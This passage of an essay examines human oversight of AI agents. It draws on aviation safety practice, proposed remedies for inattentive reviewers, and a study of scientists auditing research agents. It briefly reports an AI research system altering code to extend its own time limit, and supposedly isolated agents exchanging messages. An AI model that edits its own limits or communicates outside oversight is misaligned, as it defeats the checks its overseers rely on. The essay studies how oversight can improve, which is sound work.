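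The best example of institutions learning in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) is cybersecurity. On the early internet, malicious programs could spread from computer to computer, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Society responded mainly by strengthening its defences, without restricting access to the internet. Companies paid people to report weaknesses, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes.

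They admit that this was painful and that AI may bring another painful period, because schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work. By May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on audits and transparency, which people on both sides of the debate support.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both main parts of the argument. It argues that advanced AI will not spread slowly and that controls are not enough unless AI systems also pursue the goals people intend. Narayanan limits his own claim in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), saying that the framework holds unless something breaks the trend, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

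Even if AI does spread slowly, time alone doesn't improve oversight. Somebody has to use it to find out what goes wrong.

### How flying became safer

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants governments to regulate the most advanced AI models as they do aeroplanes. Governments would require technical tests and audits and could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, Public TV reports.

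Aviation is good evidence that safety can improve as automation spreads. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, put the worldwide risk of death at one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold during decades when computers took over much of the flying. Air traffic grew by much less than that, so total deaths also fell.

Automation, better engines and better weather forecasts helped make flying safer, but the airline industry also developed ways to learn from its mistakes. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Some weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

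Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes the names and warns the industry about the hazards it finds. NASA can't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, but it gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

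Airline crews also practise emergencies in simulators, including failures they may never face in flight. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because it feared that constant use of automation could weaken their skills.

Practice at flying by hand may not preserve all the skills a pilot needs. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. People who oversee AI agents depend on this kind of thinking, so occasional practice at the routine part of a job might preserve the wrong skill.

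After a plane crash, independent bodies such as the NTSB investigate mainly to find the causes, not to punish anyone. They have legal powers to obtain evidence, and aircraft carry recorders designed to survive a crash.

This system can still fail. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 346 people. Boeing began working on a fix after the first crash, but airlines kept flying the model in the meantime.

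AI has only parts of what aviation has:

| Aviation | AI |
|---|---|
| Confidential reporting, usually without penalty for honest mistakes | Voluntary disclosures by companies and some legal duties to report |
| Regular simulator practice with failures | Many test environments for agents, but few for the people who oversee them |
| Encouragement to practise flying by hand | Practice without AI, if an employer chooses to provide it |
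| Independent investigators with legal powers | Investigators whom the company invites, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack |

Legal duties to report incidents leave gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds key limitations in the European duty and warns of underreporting. A company must also recognise an incident and decide that the duty applies before it reports anything. An aviation-style scheme would take reports from individuals. Under such a scheme, an on-call employee who saw supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages could have reported it without waiting for managers to decide whether the duty applied.

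In aviation, people notice crashes, and pilots share the danger with their passengers. Much AI use lacks these advantages, but AI has a different one because a few companies supply most of the leading models and can correct a fault for every user at once.

### Remedies for weak checking

Even a good reporting system depends on people noticing faults. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to help them, drawn mostly from research on automation and human attention. They ran no trials of these measures themselves, and the evidence varies:

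| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own view before seeing the AI's; say what would change your mind | Mixed experimental results |
| Decision design | Review related actions together; set limits within which the agent needs no approval | Users reject plans much more often than single actions |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant errors; track whether reviews get shorter | Airports plant fictional weapons in X-ray scans |
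| Training | Do some of the work without AI; learn to notice your own fatigue | Experience in aviation, with limits |
| Workload and scheduling | Take breaks, work in shifts and rotate between tasks | Research on declining attention |
| Role design | Stop rewarding volume; choose approvers who don't benefit from approving | Mostly argument, though Robodebt shows the harm that targets can do |

The paper presents two of its measures as new proposals, and neither has been tested. One would track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other would track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could reveal the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

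Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice. For example, some of the 199 participants had to decide before they saw the advice, and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the advice did. But in the heart-sound trial, people who answered first ended up less accurate than those who saw the AI's recommendation at the start.

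An organisation can't assume that having its staff record their own answers before seeing the AI's will help them. The practice may still be worth using in some cases, because the recorded answers show how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing the AI's. But it's impractical for much of what agents do. For example, a programmer who wrote the code before looking at the agent's version would have little use for the agent.

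Planting errors in a reviewer's work can show whether the reviewer is getting worse at catching them, which the long studies of programmers couldn't measure. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors a month for a reviewer who normally catches 60% of them, and investigates whenever the reviewer catches eight or fewer. If the reviewer still catches 60% on average, this happens in about 6% of months. If the rate has dropped to 30%, it happens in about 89% of months. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

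Planting errors might also keep people alert by making faults less rare, but this takes many more of them. If 10,000 actions contain 20 real faults, planting another 20 raises the share of faulty actions from 0.2% to only 0.4%. Raising it to 5% would take about 505 planted errors, which would then make up 96% of all faults.

Short practice sessions may be an easier way to get this benefit. In a 2007 study, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies that failed. Brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback did help people search better when targets became rare again. But it worked by making them more willing to report a target, which also tends to produce more false alarms. A firm that plants errors also has to remove any that the reviewer misses, or they will remain in its work as real faults.

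**Breaks and rotation.** Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts gives a rough idea of how much breaks could help. If breaks had kept every tester as alert as those who saw the dangerous command early in a session, testers would have refused about 17% of the 1,053 dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. That is about 36 more refusals, with about 870 commands still approved. Breaks can't help people understand a command that would be unclear to them even when rested, but they should help more in jobs that people do well when fresh, such as reading scans.

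Working without AI one day a month would take about 5% of an employee's working time. Nobody knows whether that is enough to preserve the skills needed to check AI's work, and the pilots' results suggest that the choice of exercise matters. Finding faults in prepared examples may be better practice than repeating routine work, especially with feedback. Feedback seemed to help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

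**Reviewing plans.** Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but they may have changed their minds about what they want rather than found a fault. An agent also may not follow a good plan. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past the time limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports that the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who had approved only the plan wouldn't have known about this.

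The remedies that make people think hardest may also be the least popular, though an employer can still require them. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance.

Employers who measure attention create other problems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting the data amounts to workplace surveillance and that managers could use it to judge performance. People also learn to satisfy a measure once it becomes a target. If a firm requires every review to last at least five minutes, a reviewer can leave the file open for that long without reading it. Tests that use planted errors are harder to game, as long as reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

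### What scientists do when they check an agent

Passi and Singh studied overseers who had both expertise and time, the scientists at a computational biology laboratory. (Passi is also one of Mitchell's co-authors.) The laboratory tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a scientifically acceptable way. The scientists run each task under fixed conditions, then examine the agent's output and records. Passi and Singh describe how the scientists audit finished work, monitor an analysis and steer an agent before it starts.

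In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those speeds across the group. The agent's results fell within the accepted range, so the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they audited its steps, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group.

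The answer was close to correct by luck. Suppose five flies move at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres a second. Their average is 10. An agent that measures only the third fly also gets 10, but if it measures only the first, it gets 8. Someone who checks only the final number can't tell which fly the agent will pick next time.

The scientists found this fault because they had records and knew the proper method. Records alone can be overwhelming. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about where American presidents were born. The log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is quicker, but the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

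A few well-chosen signs can make monitoring manageable. In another task, the agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was planted on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines didn't, something had already gone wrong. He could check this at a glance without reading every step the agent took.

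But the plot couldn't reveal every mistake. The programming language Python starts numbering lists at zero, while MATLAB, another language, starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The legs still alternate, and the code runs without errors. Most labels remain correct, because only those next to a change between planted and swinging are wrong. A reviewer has to know about this mistake to look for it.

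The scientists also disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. An agent given a short prompt had to choose more of the method itself and could misunderstand the task. But if the scientists wrote a detailed prompt, they risked doing the difficult thinking for the agent, which would defeat the purpose of both the test and the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt, but it cost more to run.

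Passi and Singh conclude that users can't be responsible for supervising systems that nobody designed for supervision. They recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, provide clear controls for limiting an agent, and show only the information that matters for the task. They ask organisations to secure access to incident records before buying an agent, give overseers time, training and authority to stop the work, and set up review by teams as well as individuals.

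These recommendations are sensible, but the fieldwork doesn't test them or show how many faults the scientists missed. The laboratory was also unusually well placed to find faults, because its purpose was to test agents. An office worker using an agent under a deadline has less time and often no agreed method to compare the agent's work against.

### What has to happen for oversight to improve

The history of aviation and the laboratory's work suggest that oversight improves when faults come to light, someone is paid to look for them, and the lessons reach people who can change the system. Few uses of AI meet all of these conditions:

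| Setting | Do faults come to light? | Is someone paid to look? | Do lessons reach people who can change the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Usually, through crashes and reports of near misses | Yes | Usually, but too slowly with the 737 MAX |
| Software firms | Often, through tests and failures, though silent defects can last | Yes, but reviewers have more to read | Quickly for the firm's own code, less reliably for the AI model |
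| Hospitals | Sometimes late, because a patient's outcome takes time | Yes, often alongside other work | If the hospital tells the supplier and the supplier acts |
| AI companies' own agents | Often, if someone examines the records | Yes, with more monitoring since July 2026 | Too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack |
| Private advice | Rarely | Only at the provider, if at all | If the provider recognises the pattern |

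Wider use can help reveal faults. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake once in a million actions. A firm that uses it for 10,000 actions a year would expect to see the mistake once a century. If all the provider's customers together use it for a billion actions a year, they would encounter the mistake about 1,000 times a year, which is plenty of evidence for a repair.

The provider benefits only if it hears about enough of those cases. If users notice 40% of the mistakes and report 1% of those, the provider receives four reports a year, which staff could easily overlook among thousands of other complaints. If users report half, it receives 200. The provider could increase the number of reports by making them easy to send and telling users what it fixed, or it could search its own records for similar cases. It would still need paid staff to read the reports, and those staff would need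 enough authority to get the system changed.
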